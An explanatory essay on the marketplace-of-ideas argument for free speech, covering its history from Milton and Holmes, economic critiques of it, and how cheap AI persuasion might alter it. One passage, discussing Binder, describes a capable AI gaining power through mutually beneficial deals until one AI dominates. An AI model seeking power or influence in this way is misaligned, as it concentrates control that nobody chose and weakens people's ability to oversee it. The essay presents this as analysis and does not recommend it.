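# Cheap AI persuasion and the marketplace of ideas

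## The marketplace of ideas and what AI changes in it

The marketplace of ideas is the claim that free competition between ideas tends to bring out truth and correct error. It is one of the main arguments for freedom of speech, especially in American constitutional law. The argument compares ideas to goods in a market. Anyone may offer an idea, everyone else may accept or reject it, and over time the better ideas should gain ground. Scholars have long doubted that ideas behave enough like goods for this to work. Their doubts matter more now that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have learned from enormous amounts of text to write and converse, and can produce a competent case for almost any position in seconds and for almost nothing.

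### From Milton to Holmes

The argument predates the marketplace metaphor. In *Areopagitica* (1644), the English poet John Milton attacked an order of Parliament that required printers to get an official's licence before publishing. In his best-known line, he asked rhetorically who ever knew truth to come off worse "in a free and open encounter". Much of the pamphlet is more practical. Milton complained that licensing insults readers because it treats them as too weak to face "three sheets of paper without a licenser". He also argued that open publication is safer than whispering from house to house, because a printed argument is easier to refute and plenty of people make it their profession to defend the truth. He held those people responsible if they neglected the job.

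Milton used images of trade when he wrote about truth, although accounts of the marketplace of ideas often say that neither he nor Mill did. He called truth "our richest merchandise" and compared licensing to an enemy blocking the nation's ports. In the passage that heads Liberty Fund's *John Milton on the tyranny of government licensed printing (1644)*, he insisted that truth and understanding are "not such wares as to be monopolized". He used these images to attack monopoly, and did not argue that an idea's success with the public is a sign of its truth. He also described the customer unflatteringly, as a wealthy man who finds religion too fiddly to keep accounts of, hands the whole business over to a respected clergyman, and thinks no more about it.

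John Stuart Mill's argument for free speech in *On Liberty* (1859) rests on human fallibility and doesn't rely on the idea of a market. He argued that people who silence an opinion because they are sure it is false treat their own certainty as absolute certainty. He added that stifling an opinion would be an evil even if we could be sure it was false. The American free speech advocates Nadine Strossen and Greg Lukianoff restate this reasoning as three cases in *Does free speech ‘inevitably’ lead towards truth?* They say open argument helps whether a person is wrong, partly wrong or wholly right, if only because people who never hear a bad idea tested forget why they rejected it.

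The market metaphor dates from 1919, when Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented from a US Supreme Court decision upholding twenty-year prison sentences for a group of Russian immigrants. Their leaflets had denounced the sending of American troops to Russia and called for a general strike. In the dissent, excerpted in the National Constitution Center's *Abrams v. United States (1919)*, Holmes wrote that the best test of truth is the power of a thought "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". He called this the theory of the Constitution, and also an experiment. He accepted that government could step in where an emergency made it immediately dangerous "to leave the correction of evil counsels to time", but saw no such emergency in "a silly leaflet by an unknown man". That was partly a judgement about scale, and an unknown man with a language model can now produce many leaflets.

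The phrase "marketplace of ideas", which Holmes never wrote, was in the Supreme Court's reports by 1953. In *United States v. Rumely*, Justice William O. Douglas wrote of a publisher who "bids for the minds of men in the market place of ideas". The legal scholar Gregory Brazeal credits the phrase to a later source, a 1965 concurring opinion by Justice William Brennan. Douglas was adapting an image already in use. The lawyer Morris Ernst had said in *The First Freedom* (1946) that freedom of thought exists to create "a market place" in which truth has a fair chance of winning.

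Vile's *United States v. Rumely (1953)* recounts that Edward Rumely had refused to tell a congressional committee who was buying political books in bulk from his organisation for others to read. According to Douglas, the organisation had spent about $2 million in under four years, and one customer had it send a book on compulsory medical care to 15,550 libraries. So when the phrase "marketplace of ideas" entered American law, it described well-funded mass persuasion, unlike Milton's encounter between two opponents.

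### Three claims under one name

The media-law scholar Jared Schroeder (2022) argues that the marketplace metaphor has never had one settled meaning. People who use it may mean that truth wins in open competition, or only that competition identifies truth better than any authority would, or that false speech is safe to allow because other people will correct it. Evidence can refute one of these claims without refuting the others.

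Hardly any serious defender of free speech now makes the boldest claim, that truth wins. Strossen says the view that good ideas must prevail has no merit. Lukianoff regards it as a straw man, because free speech is necessary but not sufficient for finding truth, and some bad ideas, such as the flat Earth, seem to survive any amount of evidence. Steven Shiffrin (1986), in his encyclopedia entry *Marketplace of Ideas*, points out that Holmes never said truth usually emerges, only that the market is the best test of it. Shiffrin also notes that Milton's "free and open" encounter is a stricter condition than market competition. A market can have gatekeepers, and if the owners of newspapers and broadcasters keep an idea out, we learn little about its merits from its failure.

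The claim that competition judges ideas better than authority does is comparative, and it is much harder to refute. Strossen borrows an argument from the law professor Melville Nimmer, who said that if public acceptance is not the best test, the test must be acceptance by some narrower group, and asked which group that would be. Her example is the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Officials and experts condemned it from early 2020 and major outlets suppressed it, but by the spring of 2021 it was again considered a hypothesis worth serious attention. The episode is good evidence that authorities can close a question too early, but a single case can't show how often they do so, or how often open debate goes wrong.

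Suppose open debate leaves the public wrong on three factual questions in ten. That would refute the claim that truth wins, but open debate would still be the better method if a board of official fact-judges got four in ten wrong. An experiment in which people fall for falsehoods therefore can't show that the board is better unless someone also measures the board's error rate. If cheap AI persuasion raised the public's error rate to five in ten, the board would look better, unless AI had also misled the board.

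The belief that falsehood is safe rests on counter-speech, which means answering a false or harmful claim with more speech instead of restricting it. The Supreme Court described the idea in *Dennis v. United States (1951)*: "speech can rebut speech, propaganda will answer propaganda". The Court called this a hypothesis, and in the same case upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders. For the hypothesis to hold, somebody has to bother to answer, the answer has to reach the people who heard the falsehood, and it has to undo the damage. The third condition may fail even when the first two are met. Thorson and Stohler (2022) examine what they call belief echoes, effects on people's attitudes that linger after a correction. A voter may accept that a story about a politician's corruption was false and still like the politician a little less.

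### What the comparison with a market assumes

In an ordinary market, supply is how much producers will offer at a given price, and demand is how much buyers will purchase at that price. Competition improves a product like bread because buyers who choose badly find out quickly and bear the consequences themselves, so a baker who sells stale loaves loses customers.

The discipline weakens if either condition is missing. Buyers of used cars often cannot tell a sound car from a wreck, an example of what economists call imperfect information. The philosopher Dan Williams, in *The marketplace of rationalizations* (2022), draws on a long line of economic research into how scarce and unevenly spread information makes markets fail, and how signals and screening devices can partly repair them. An externality, by contrast, is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the exchange.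 The usual example is factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' laundry, when neither the factory's owner nor its customers pay for the damage.

Both notions also apply to ideas. An idea-consumer is anyone who meets an idea and may come to believe it. Idea-consumers mostly give attention and effort rather than money, and often can't find out with reasonable effort whether a claim is true. When a parent believes a false rumour about a vaccine, other people's children may catch the disease. Alvin Goldman and James Cox, Robert Sparrow and Robert Goodin, and Brazeal have all based critiques of the marketplace of ideas on such differences between ideas and goods.

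### Reasons and manipulation

Persuading people means changing what they believe. A speaker can do this by giving reasons, which are considerations that bear on whether the claim is true and that the listener can weigh. A speaker can also manipulate people, for example by inventing a source, posing as a neighbour, or exploiting a fear unrelated to the question. A chatbot that makes up a drug trial may shift a reader's opinion as much as one that cites a real trial.

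In *Free Speech and Justified True Belief* (2019), the legal scholar Joseph Blocher proposes that free speech should aim at knowledge, roughly true belief held for good reasons, rather than true belief alone. On this view, how someone comes to a belief matters even when the belief is true. A lucky guess is not knowledge, and neither is an accurate belief that someone produced by lying. Blocher gives the example of a prosecutor who tricks a jury into convicting a guilty defendant. The jurors' belief is true, but a court might still throw out the verdict. Similarly, a doctor and a palm reader can make the same correct forecast about an operation, but only the doctor has given the patient good reason to believe it.

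Manipulating people into true beliefs is also a practical problem, because the same trick would have planted a false belief equally well, and the person who fell for it has no way of noticing if the facts later change. A public that holds accurate beliefs through manipulation is therefore badly placed to correct itself. The line between manipulation and honest persuasion is hard to draw in practice, since a message made up entirely of true facts can give reasons and still mislead by leaving out everything inconvenient. Honest persuasion is not necessarily less effective than manipulation. In *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Williams and the host discuss why good-faith rational persuasion is underrated and why the danger from misinformation may be overblown.

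### Three changes that can come apart

"Cheap AI persuasion" covers three developments. One is a lower cost of producing content. A language model could have drafted the pamphlets of Rumely's organisation for almost nothing, but the organisation would still have had to print them, post them and get librarians to shelve them. Cheaper writing therefore lowers only part of the cost of persuasion.

AI could also increase the effect of each exposure, meaning each occasion on which a message reaches a person and gets their attention. Researchers measure this persuasion effect as the difference in attitude or belief between people who encountered the persuader and a comparison group who did not. AI could cut the cost of writing without changing the effect, if the model argued no better than the copywriter it replaced, or it could increase the effect without saving anyone money.

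Then there is greater volume, the sheer amount of content in circulation. The legal scholar G. Michael Parsons (2020) separates competition for acceptance by an individual from competition for exposure across society, and volume belongs to the latter. A rough formula shows how the pieces fit:

total influence = messages produced × share that anyone attends to × persuasion effect

If a campaign sends ten times as many messages to readers who have no more time than before, the share that gets read may fall to a tenth of what it was, leaving total influence unchanged. A large persuasion effect in a laboratory, where participants have agreed to pay attention, shows only how much a message influences people who read it.

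A greater volume of messages might do harm even if no message became more persuasive. In *The Economic Epidemiology of Ideas*, the economist David McAdams (2026) models a population in which people meet ideas, receive private and partly reliable signals about whether each is true, and keep the ones that seem likely enough. As people produce more ideas, the population's resulting body of knowledge becomes less accurate. This makes people worse off whenever new ideas are sufficiently unlikely to be true, which McAdams takes as a reason to value institutions, such as academic journals, that make new ideas harder to circulate. This is a theoretical result about ideas in general, and it depends on how good the new ideas are, but it challenges the intuition behind "more speech" that additional ideas can only help. People who answer falsehoods can also use the same cheap tools as those who spread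 them.

### What counts as better or worse

The marketplace claim is about truth and error, so the natural way to judge public discourse is by whether people's beliefs become more accurate and their errors get corrected. By this standard, we can't tell whether a large persuasion effect is good or bad without knowing whether it moved people toward the truth or away from it. Accuracy and error correction can also conflict. If everyone consulted the same well-informed chatbot, average accuracy might rise while the chatbot's few mistakes became harder to correct, because nobody nearby would believe anything different. Strossen lists other justifications for free speech, including self-government, personal autonomy and tolerance. A society could reasonably protect speech for those reasons even if its members' beliefs were getting less accurate.

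Shiffrin raises a difficulty for any such standard. To check whether the market is the best test of truth, one needs another test to compare it with, and Holmes's argument seems to deny that a better one exists. The difficulty is manageable for many factual questions, such as the date of an election or the result of a vaccine trial, because the answer does not depend on who wins an argument about it. An experimenter can choose claims already known to be true or false and see which ones people come to believe. But if a chatbot changes someone's mind about whether a tax is fair, the change shows that the chatbot is persuasive, and the experimenter cannot score it for accuracy.

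## How ideas differ from goods that are bought and sold

Brazeal's 2011 article on the marketplace of ideas, *How Much Does a Belief Cost?*, compares taking up an idea with buying a toaster. When someone buys a toaster, the shop hands over the appliance, the customer hands over perhaps $30, and each prefers what they got to what they gave up. Now suppose the customer's neighbour remarks that the town's water is unsafe, and the customer believes it. The neighbour has supplied an idea and the customer has taken it up, but it is much harder than with the toaster to say what the customer gave up or what the neighbour gained.

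### What changes hands

Usually no money changes hands when someone accepts an idea. People do pay for newspapers and books, but they are paying for access to the words, and a reader pays the same whether or not the book convinces them. Besides spending attention and effort, people may give political support or esteem in exchange for ideas, as the legal scholar Daniel Hemel notes in *Economic Perspectives on Free Speech* (2019). None of these works quite like a price, because nobody states in advance what a belief will require of the person who accepts it. Someone who believes a neighbour's rumour about the water may spend years buying bottled water without having agreed to that when they heard the rumour.

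A person who shares an idea still has it. When toasters are scarce, customers compete for them and the price goes up, but any number of people can hold the same belief without leaving less of it for others. So if ideas compete, it can't be through consumers bidding against each other for a limited stock.

No one can shut other people out of an idea, either. Copyright protects an author's wording and a patent protects an invention, but neither covers ideas as such. As Sparrow and Goodin point out in *The competition of ideas* (2001), nobody owes the philosopher John Rawls royalties for discussing his "original position" in their own words. (The original position is a thought experiment about choosing fair rules for a society without knowing one's own place in it.) A publisher can refuse to give a book to people who haven't paid, but it can't stop readers from telling them about the ideas in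 it.

Belief is also rarely a matter of choice. A customer can decide to buy a toaster, but if offered $1,000 to believe that the Earth is flat, the same customer could at most pretend to. People choose what to read, whom to listen to and how carefully to check, and these choices influence their beliefs without determining them. This matters because economists usually infer what people want from what they choose. Buying a blue toaster reveals something about a customer's taste, but if the customer comes to believe that the water is unsafe, it would be odd to conclude that the customer wanted to believe it.

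Ideas are harder to replace one at a time than goods are. Some follow logically from others, and many more are hard to hold separately. A household can replace its toaster without changing the rest of the kitchen, but a person who decides that a vaccine is dangerous will probably have to revise some opinions about doctors and regulators too, or explain why they recommend it. So a person may reject a claim because it fits badly with their other beliefs, and that rejection is no evidence against the claim.

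### Commodities, franchises and networks

How much these differences matter depends on what a market needs. Sparrow and Goodin distinguish the conditions a market needs to exist from those it needs to work well. For a market to exist, there must be property rights and contracts, goods that one person can transfer to another, and differences in taste, since people swap only when each prefers what the other has. For it to work well, the law must also stop people from taking things or bribing judges. Sellers must be able to exclude people who don't pay, and the goods must come in variable quantities and not keep getting cheaper to supply as a seller grows. Buyers and sellers must be free to enter, none of them can be able to move the price alone, and everyone must know exactly what is on offer. When all these conditions hold, the market settles at a price where nobody wants to make further trades.

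A market for information can't meet the last requirement, that buyers be perfectly informed, even in principle. If the buyer already knew what the seller knew, there would be nothing to buy. Sparrow and Goodin call this objection devastating, though they raise it only in a footnote. It seems less serious than that, since no actual market has perfectly informed buyers, and people still buy used cars without knowing everything the seller knows. On their own scheme, imperfect information only makes a market work badly. Ownership and transfer are necessary for a market to exist at all, so their objections on those points are more serious.

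Sparrow and Goodin try three ways of fitting ideas into a market. One, treating ideas as commodities like fish on a stall, fails for most of the reasons already given, and because it is unclear what the consumer would give in exchange. They consider whether the currency could be fervour, so that people "pay" more for better ideas by believing them more strongly. But one person's fervent belief in an idea doesn't deprive anyone else of it, and it is hard to see how the idea's originator would profit.

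A franchise seems a better, though imperfect, analogy for ideas. McDonald's lets a restaurant owner use its name and products in return for a fee or a share of the profits, and it still has the name afterwards. It also sells a package, and ideas come bundled too. But McDonald's can stop a rival from selling a "Big Mac", and no one has a similar power to stop a stranger from holding an idea. A political party comes close to having this power because it can decide who stands for election in its name, but it can't stop anyone from agreeing with it.

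The last possibility is a network, such as the telephone system, where each new subscriber makes the service more useful to existing ones. People who share ideas find it easier to deal with one another, so a belief can be useful mainly because other people hold it. The comparison also explains why believers so often give their ideas away, since existing members gain when newcomers join for free. However, networks tend to grow until one of them includes everybody. Sparrow and Goodin suggest that this may explain how a single outlook can come to dominate a society without a conspiracy. The kind of market that ideas most resemble is therefore one in which competition tends to disappear.

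A defender of free speech could answer that nobody meant the metaphor so literally. That is a fair reply from someone who claims only that open argument exposes more errors than censorship does, because argument doesn't need property rights. Sparrow and Goodin themselves accept that ideas compete and that there is a case for leaving them alone. Their analysis is more damaging to the argument that free speech must produce good ideas because free markets produce good products.

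### The market for adherents

Sparrow and Goodin then reverse the metaphor and describe a market for adherents, in which producers of ideas compete for believers rather than consumers competing for the best ideas. People's belief is the good on sale, and the producers are trying to acquire it. They may benefit from having many followers because followers bring social power. Commercial media firms often work in a similar way, selling an audience to advertisers as well as news to the audience.

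This version explains how an idea could win, which the market for ideas left obscure. Each new adherent is another advocate, who may convince others, and a large following can pay for advertising and organise meetings. But this version also removes the reason to expect the winning idea to be true, because a producer who wants adherents gains from whatever attracts them. Sparrow and Goodin list intimidation, bribery and disinformation about opponents among the producer's possible strategies, and note that politicians assemble packages of rewards and threats that have little to do with truth. Even without such tactics, truth would reliably win only if people always preferred true ideas to false ones, which Sparrow and Goodin consider highly unlikely.

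Suppose an accurate account of a new tax would win over 40 listeners in 100 and an exaggerated one would win over 55. If both cost the same to produce, a campaign that wants followers will exaggerate. But if 20 of the 55 later discover the exaggeration and leave, the campaign ends up with 35 and would have done better to be accurate. Producers competing for followers can therefore have good reason to tell the truth, but only if enough listeners discover exaggerations and care enough to leave. Competition alone doesn't give producers this reason, and a rival who exaggerates more successfully may make it harder for them to stay honest.

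Sparrow and Goodin allow for a different defence of free political speech. Competition for votes might give people more of what they want, and satisfying people's wants is worth something. They insist only that we recognise that truth is just one part of what people want.

### Efficiency is not truth

Goldman and Cox (1996), in *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas*, attack a more precise claim, which they call the market-for-speech thesis. It holds that people will possess more truth in total if only market forces regulate speech than if the government regulates it or private bodies regulate it by non-market means. To make sense of "more truth in total", we need a way to score beliefs. Goldman (2009), in *Social Epistemology*, gives a true belief the highest value, a false belief the lowest, and suspended judgement a value in between. Being 90% sure of something true also scores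 higher than being 70% sure of it. With such scores, we can compare two sets of rules for public speech by the beliefs that people end up with.

According to the argument against the thesis, economic theory does not support the claim that an unregulated market in speech maximises truth, even if the market is perfect. Economists have shown that a perfectly competitive market is efficient, in the sense that no one can get more of what they want without someone else getting less. This kind of efficiency is about satisfying people's preferences, whatever they are, which is not the same as giving people true beliefs.

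Sparrow and Goodin, drawing on Goldman's later work, point out that a market that satisfies people's preferences would deliver truth if truth were all they wanted from ideas. If people also want reassurance, the market will supply some mixture of the two. Imagine ten workers who can read, at the same price, either an accurate report that their factory will close or a cheerful one that it won't. If seven choose the cheerful report and believe it, the market has given all ten what they wanted, but seven are wrong about the factory. Similarly, a food market will supply plenty of doughnuts to a town that loves them, whether or not doughnuts are nutritious.

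Goldman and Cox also base an argument on the imperfections of real markets. Someone who buys information doesn't know what the message will be before buying it, and may still be unable to tell whether it is true afterward. Economists have shown that sellers in some markets will disclose the quality of their products voluntarily. If buyers assume the worst about any seller who stays silent, the seller with the best product has a reason to reveal its quality, then so does the seller with the next best, and so on until nearly everyone has disclosed. Goldman and Cox argue that this "unraveling" works only where buyers can verify the information once they have it and someone can punish sellers for lying. Those conditions rarely hold for a claim about what a trade agreement will do to wages, though they may hold for the mileage of a car.

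Lawmakers seem to share these doubts about ordinary markets. The legal scholar Thomas Joo argues in *The Worst Test of Truth* that fraud and securities law assume markets are particularly bad at identifying the truth, and that the law therefore regulates information more aggressively in markets than elsewhere. A company selling shares has to meet standards of accuracy that don't apply to a pamphlet about the economy, so anyone who wants speech to be as free as a market has to explain which market they mean.

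The argument from efficiency removes one reason for thinking that unregulated speech maximises truth, but it does not show that any regulator would do better or that competition is useless for finding truth. The economist Richard Holden, writing in The Conversation, explains that competition in ordinary goods limits a firm's power to raise prices, while competition in information limits its power to control what people believe. That is an economic argument for having several speakers, and it does not depend on efficiency.

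There is some experimental evidence that competition between sources reduces error. Goldman describes work by the economist Roger Koppl on forensic laboratories, which typically have a monopoly on the evidence from their area and know that prosecutors would like them to report a match. In a game that imitated this situation, Koppl and his colleagues found that having three senders of reports instead of one cut the error rate by two-thirds. This is still a long way from an unregulated market. Koppl proposes redesigning the system so that several laboratories examine the same evidence and the jury hears all of their reports.

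Brazeal replies differently to critics of the economic model, arguing that it can still predict behaviour even if ideas aren't traded like ordinary goods. For example, if checking a rumour takes an hour instead of a minute, we should expect fewer people to check it. If people start losing friends over an opinion, we should expect fewer to hold it, or at least to admit to it. These predictions assume only that people respond to incentives, not that anyone owns an idea. This seems right, and it is a good reason to keep using the language of supply and demand. But it doesn't justify optimism that true ideas will win. The model may correctly predict that a belief will spread because it is easy and pleasant to hold, even if the belief is false.

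### Posner and the producers of ideas

Richard Posner, an American judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, defended free speech in economic terms without relying on truth to win. In an article of 1986 he proposed that courts should allow the government to restrict speech only if

V + E < P × L / (1 + i)^n

Posner's formula allows a restriction on speech when V + E is less than P × L/(1 + i)^n. V is the value to society of the information the restriction would suppress, and E is the damage done by mistakes in separating harmful speech from valuable speech. P is the probability that the speech will cause harm, L is the size of the loss, n is the number of years before the loss occurs, and i is the interest rate used to discount it. Suppose V is 10, E is 5, P is one in ten and L is 200. If the harm is immediate, the expected loss is 20, which exceeds the 15 for V + E, so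 the restriction stands. If the harm is ten years away and the interest rate is 5%, the expected loss shrinks to about 12 and the restriction fails. The formula thus gives some arithmetic for Holmes's view that only an emergency justifies intervention.

Hemel reports the objection of another legal scholar, Peter Hammer, that the formula amounts to telling judges to make the correct decision. Hemel thinks this underrates how controversial the formula is, because judges might reasonably favor the speaker heavily, as American courts often do. The formula's focus on the producer matters more for the marketplace of ideas. The formula starts with what society loses by suppressing someone's information. It accounts for how listeners form beliefs only indirectly, through the chance that the speech does harm and the value of what they learn from it.

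The legal scholar Daniel Farber argued that producers of useful information can't collect from everyone who benefits, because nobody can stop others from using an idea. They will therefore produce too little information, and constitutional protection helps to make up for this by shielding them from regulation. Hemel counters with an objection from Kathleen Sullivan, also a legal scholar, that governments usually respond to undersupply by paying for more of the good. Nobody tries to get more national defence by deregulating it. Hemel adds that vaccines against infectious disease benefit even people who never take them, yet the government regulates vaccines heavily so that people can trust them.

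The argument about efficiency does little to undermine Posner's formula, which does not assume that competition among ideas brings out the truth. The formula's weakness is that it treats information as a valuable product that we risk having too little of. That concern was reasonable when printing and broadcasting were expensive, and it still is for careful investigations, but a shortage of competent prose is less of a worry when a language model can write it on demand.

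### Persuasion as deal-making

In *Persuasion as Market Making* (2026), Damon Binder sees persuasion more favorably than the critique so far, which suggests that producers who want adherents will say whatever attracts people. He argues that the easiest way to get people to do something is to find an action that is in their interests and show them true evidence that it is. Manipulation exists, but persuaders can do without it. Binder compares a good persuader to a market maker, a dealer who is always ready to buy and sell shares and profits from the small difference between the two prices. The dealer produces nothing tangible, but buyers and sellers both value being able to trade when they like.

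Binder's main example is Lyndon Johnson's rise in the US Senate, as told by the biographer Robert Caro. The post of Democratic leader carried almost no formal power, and its previous two holders had lost their seats. Johnson noticed that the Senate allotted committee places largely by seniority, which left many senators on committees they didn't much want. He treated all 203 committee places as possible trades and persuaded senators to swap. The swaps gave them places they valued more, and left them grateful to Johnson and afraid of displeasing him. Many of them disliked and distrusted him. Binder thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI could do the same for enormous numbers of people, by learning what each person wants and finding deals that no human would spot. It could then be extraordinarily persuasive without lying.

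Johnson's kind of persuasion is more like buying a toaster, because something changes hands, both sides gain, and the buyer soon finds out whether the goods have arrived. A senator who was promised a seat on a committee will notice if he doesn't get one, which is why true evidence works so well in this kind of persuasion. But the senator only has to believe that the deal is good for him. If he votes for a dam in exchange for the seat, he needn't have any opinion about the dam, and his vote isn't evidence of whether the dam is a good idea. As far as truth is concerned, such a deal is close to the packages of rewards that Sparrow and Goodin had in mind, even if everyone involved is honest.

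Binder's argument probably doesn't extend to ordinary political claims. Suppose a voter is deciding whether to believe that a tariff will raise wages. Her vote is very unlikely to change the election result, so she will almost certainly get the same tariff whatever she believes. Being right brings her almost no private benefit, so a persuader has little to gain by showing her that the true belief would serve her interests. She may have a much larger private stake in agreeing with her friends or feeling hopeful. A persuader looking for an arrangement that suits them both might well settle on a claim that pleases her and wins him a supporter, whether or not it is true.

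Some political claims matter to the individual who gets them wrong, such as whether a reform will cut their pension or when voter registration closes. Binder's account should work better for these claims, and an honest adviser should have something to sell. His account may also apply to people whose support is worth buying, such as a newspaper owner or a popular podcaster, who can then influence others by more traditional means. Binder doesn't measure how much persuasion works through mutual benefit, and we can't infer it from a single exceptionally gifted politician. He is also writing about how an AI might gain power, not whether it would make public opinion more accurate.

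Binder's conclusion about power fits the critique of markets well. Each person might gain from dealing with a very capable AI while preferring that it not become so powerful. Anyone who refused the deal would lose the whole benefit and barely slow the AI down. A series of honest, mutually beneficial exchanges could therefore create an externality, a concentration of power that nobody wanted. Competing AIs might make better offers and limit what any one of them can take, but he worries that small advantages could compound until one of them wins.

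### Where AI alters the comparison

AI does not change most of the differences between ideas and goods such as toasters. A chatbot that convinces one person of a claim can still use the same claim with others. Nobody owns the idea, and people do not choose beliefs the way they choose purchases. Cheaper or better writing also does not close the gap between satisfying readers' preferences and giving them true beliefs, because a language model can give readers who want reassurance more of it, in better prose.

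The market for adherents changes more. A campaign that once paid a copywriter for two versions of an appeal can now generate hundreds and keep the one that wins over the most people. This selects for attractiveness, so it favors the truth only where the truth happens to be attractive. Because ideas come in bundles, a campaign can also tie a new claim to beliefs people already hold. A human writer has to suit the average reader, but a campaign can use a chatbot to find out what each person believes and connect the claim to that. The technique isn't harmful in itself, since it would also help a doctor explain a vaccine to a nervous patient. But it does make people less likely to reject claims that fit poorly with their other beliefs, whether those claims are true or false.

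Hemel observes that truths are generally more expensive to produce than falsehoods, and AI may make them even more expensive relative to falsehoods. If an investigation costs $900 and writing up any story costs $100, an honest report costs ten times as much as an invented one. If AI makes the writing free, the honest report still costs $900 and the invented one costs nothing. AI can also make some investigations cheaper, especially those that consist of reading documents, so the size of the gap will depend on the subject.

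Many people now pay a monthly fee for a chatbot, which makes the chatbot a good that its owner can sell and withhold. The fee covers many kinds of task, from debugging a program to explaining a tariff. Customers find out quickly whether the program runs, but they may never find out whether the explanation was right. They may therefore trust a chatbot on matters they can't check because it has done well on tasks they can. This could benefit the public if companies that sell reliability find it easier to make a chatbot accurate about everything than about only some subjects. It could also lead people to accept a chatbot's errors, or its owner's opinions, because they have good reason to trust it about something else.

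## What people want from ideas and what they can check

A company that sells a chatbot has no commercial reason to make its explanations accurate unless customers want accuracy and can recognise it. Newspapers and political parties depend on their audiences in the same way. The consumption-side critique of the marketplace of ideas is about this dependence and how people come to hold beliefs, regardless of who is free to speak.

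The argument is that competition gives people more of whatever they reward, and they reward comfort, belonging and entertainment as well as truth. Even when they want the truth, they often can't tell which claims are true. Their mistakes about political questions mostly harm other people, so they have little reason to try harder. When they do try, they err in predictable directions, so the mistakes of a million people don't cancel out. If all this is right, open competition could continue indefinitely without moving a population toward the truth.

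If nobody could check ideas, competition would not reward truth, even among people who wanted nothing else. But people don't need to be experts to check them well enough, just as a market for bread works without expert bakers among the customers, as long as the customers notice when the bread is stale. The legal scholar Stanley Ingber therefore overstates the requirement in *The Marketplace of Ideas* (1984) when he writes that the model needs citizens whose judgements are "both sophisticated and intricately rational".

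### What audiences reward

Newspapers provide good evidence that producers adapt to their audiences. In *The marketplace of rationalizations*, Williams cites research showing that papers with mainly Democratic readers gave significantly more coverage to scandals involving Republican politicians, while papers with Republican readers did the reverse. Coverage of the budget deficit showed a similar pattern, depending on which party held the presidency. Journalists can slant the news this way without printing falsehoods, by choosing which true stories to tell and how prominently, and economists who study media bias find this much more common than fabrication.

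When somebody other than the reader pays for a book, readers' preferences no longer determine whether it gets printed. Edward Rumely's bulk customers, for example, bought political books for other people to read. A publisher with such customers has to satisfy them, and needs readers only to open the book, which they can still refuse to do.

### Ignorance, indulgence and rationalization

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that voters often have good reason to stay uninformed. Suppose a tariff would cost a voter's household $1,000, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding whether it passes. Getting the question right is then worth a hundredth of a cent to her, too little to justify even a minute of reading. Staying uninformed because learning takes more effort than it is worth to the individual is called rational ignorance. A rationally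 ignorant voter would accept the truth if learning it took no effort, and until then she may well admit that she doesn't know.

Ignorance of this sort may do little harm. If 900 voters in 1,000 know nothing about a question and vote at random, they split roughly evenly, and the 100 who have studied it decide the result. Ignorance does more harm when uninformed voters lean the same way. If 60% of the 900 favour the wrong answer, it wins by 540 votes to 460, even though every informed voter opposes it.

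The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that voters are biased and that a lack of information doesn't explain the bias. People get satisfaction from certain beliefs, such as that foreigners are to blame for lost jobs, and they sacrifice accuracy for that satisfaction when being wrong does them little harm. Caplan calls this rational irrationality. *Ideas of the Marketplace II*, a post on the legal blog Double Aspect, quotes his view that consumers of ideas mainly seek "comfort and entertainment".

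Voters in Caplan's theory are more confident than voters in Downs's. Someone who only lacked information about tariffs ought to be unsure about them, yet plenty of people who have never studied trade hold firm opinions on it. Caplan's theory also implies that voters would be more careful if they personally lost something by being wrong. A voter who had to bet a month's wages on whether a tariff would increase employment should become less certain or start reading about trade.

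Williams also begins with people who want to hold particular beliefs, but he adds that they can't simply choose what to believe. They need reasons that seem to bear on whether the claim is true, even if they have already settled on the conclusion. Williams calls such reasons rationalizations and points out that other people can produce them. When millions of people want to believe that their party deserves power, commentators can earn money, attention and prestige by supplying the arguments.

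Customers can't use a claim they recognise as false to justify anything, so suppliers have reason to use accurate facts, carefully selected, and to present themselves as impartial. Williams compares suppliers to defence lawyers, who also vary in how good a case they can make for a conclusion chosen in advance.

Williams cites three kinds of evidence that partisans want particular beliefs and don't simply hold on to whatever they already think. They will pay to avoid hearing the other side's arguments, although on the standard economic account nobody should refuse free information. Republican voters largely accepted their party's reversals on trade and foreign policy under Donald Trump, while right-wing media kept supplying reasons to fear the Democrats. They apparently found their views on trade easy to replace, and the belief they wanted to protect was about the two parties. Finally, when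 partisans accepted a fact-checker's correction of a claim that favoured their party, they supported the party as much as before.

That last finding resembles the belief echoes that Thorson and Stohler describe but has a different explanation. In a belief echo, the false story changes people's attitudes and the correction fails to reverse the change. On Williams's account, the story never had much influence, because the partisan would have found another reason to support the party. A fact-checker who sees only that support didn't change after the correction can't tell which explanation applies.

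Williams describes his article as speculative, and people who choose news that fits their views may still want the truth. A reader with good reason to think one newspaper reliable will sensibly trust other sources that agree with it. Paying to avoid an opposing argument is harder to explain this way.

### Used cars and old errors

People who do want the truth can reward it only if they recognise it. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how a market can fail when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose half the cars for sale are sound and half are lemons, or bad cars. A sound car is worth $8,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer, and a lemon is worth $2,000 to its owner and $4,000 to a buyer. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value to them, $7,000. Owners of sound cars won't sell at that price, so only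 lemons remain on sale, and once buyers realise this they will pay at most $4,000. The sound cars go unsold even though they are worth more to buyers than to their owners.

A careful report and an invented one may also look alike to the reader. If both receive the same attention and trust, the careful reporter does more work for no greater reward, and may eventually stop being careful. The owner of a defective car finds out when it breaks down, but Brazeal points out that a false idea may go undetected for centuries. Physicians bled their patients for some two thousand years, and whenever a patient recovered, the treatment seemed to have worked.

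Another difference is that Akerlof's buyers know they can't judge the cars, so they offer less for all of them. A reader who doesn't realise that she can't judge a report will trust a bad one as much as a good one would deserve. If she becomes suspicious of everything, she will reject careful reports too. Learning that many claims are false therefore doesn't make people better judges unless they also learn which ones are false.

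Akerlof noted that guarantees, brand names and licences help markets cope with buyers' uncertainty about quality. Likewise, readers can judge the record of a newspaper or scientific journal more easily than its latest claim. Brazeal calls intermediaries that judge ideas on other people's behalf "idea-rating agents". But a good reputation protects the truth only if readers award it for accuracy. Williams observes that suppliers of rationalizations also build brands that their customers consider reliable.

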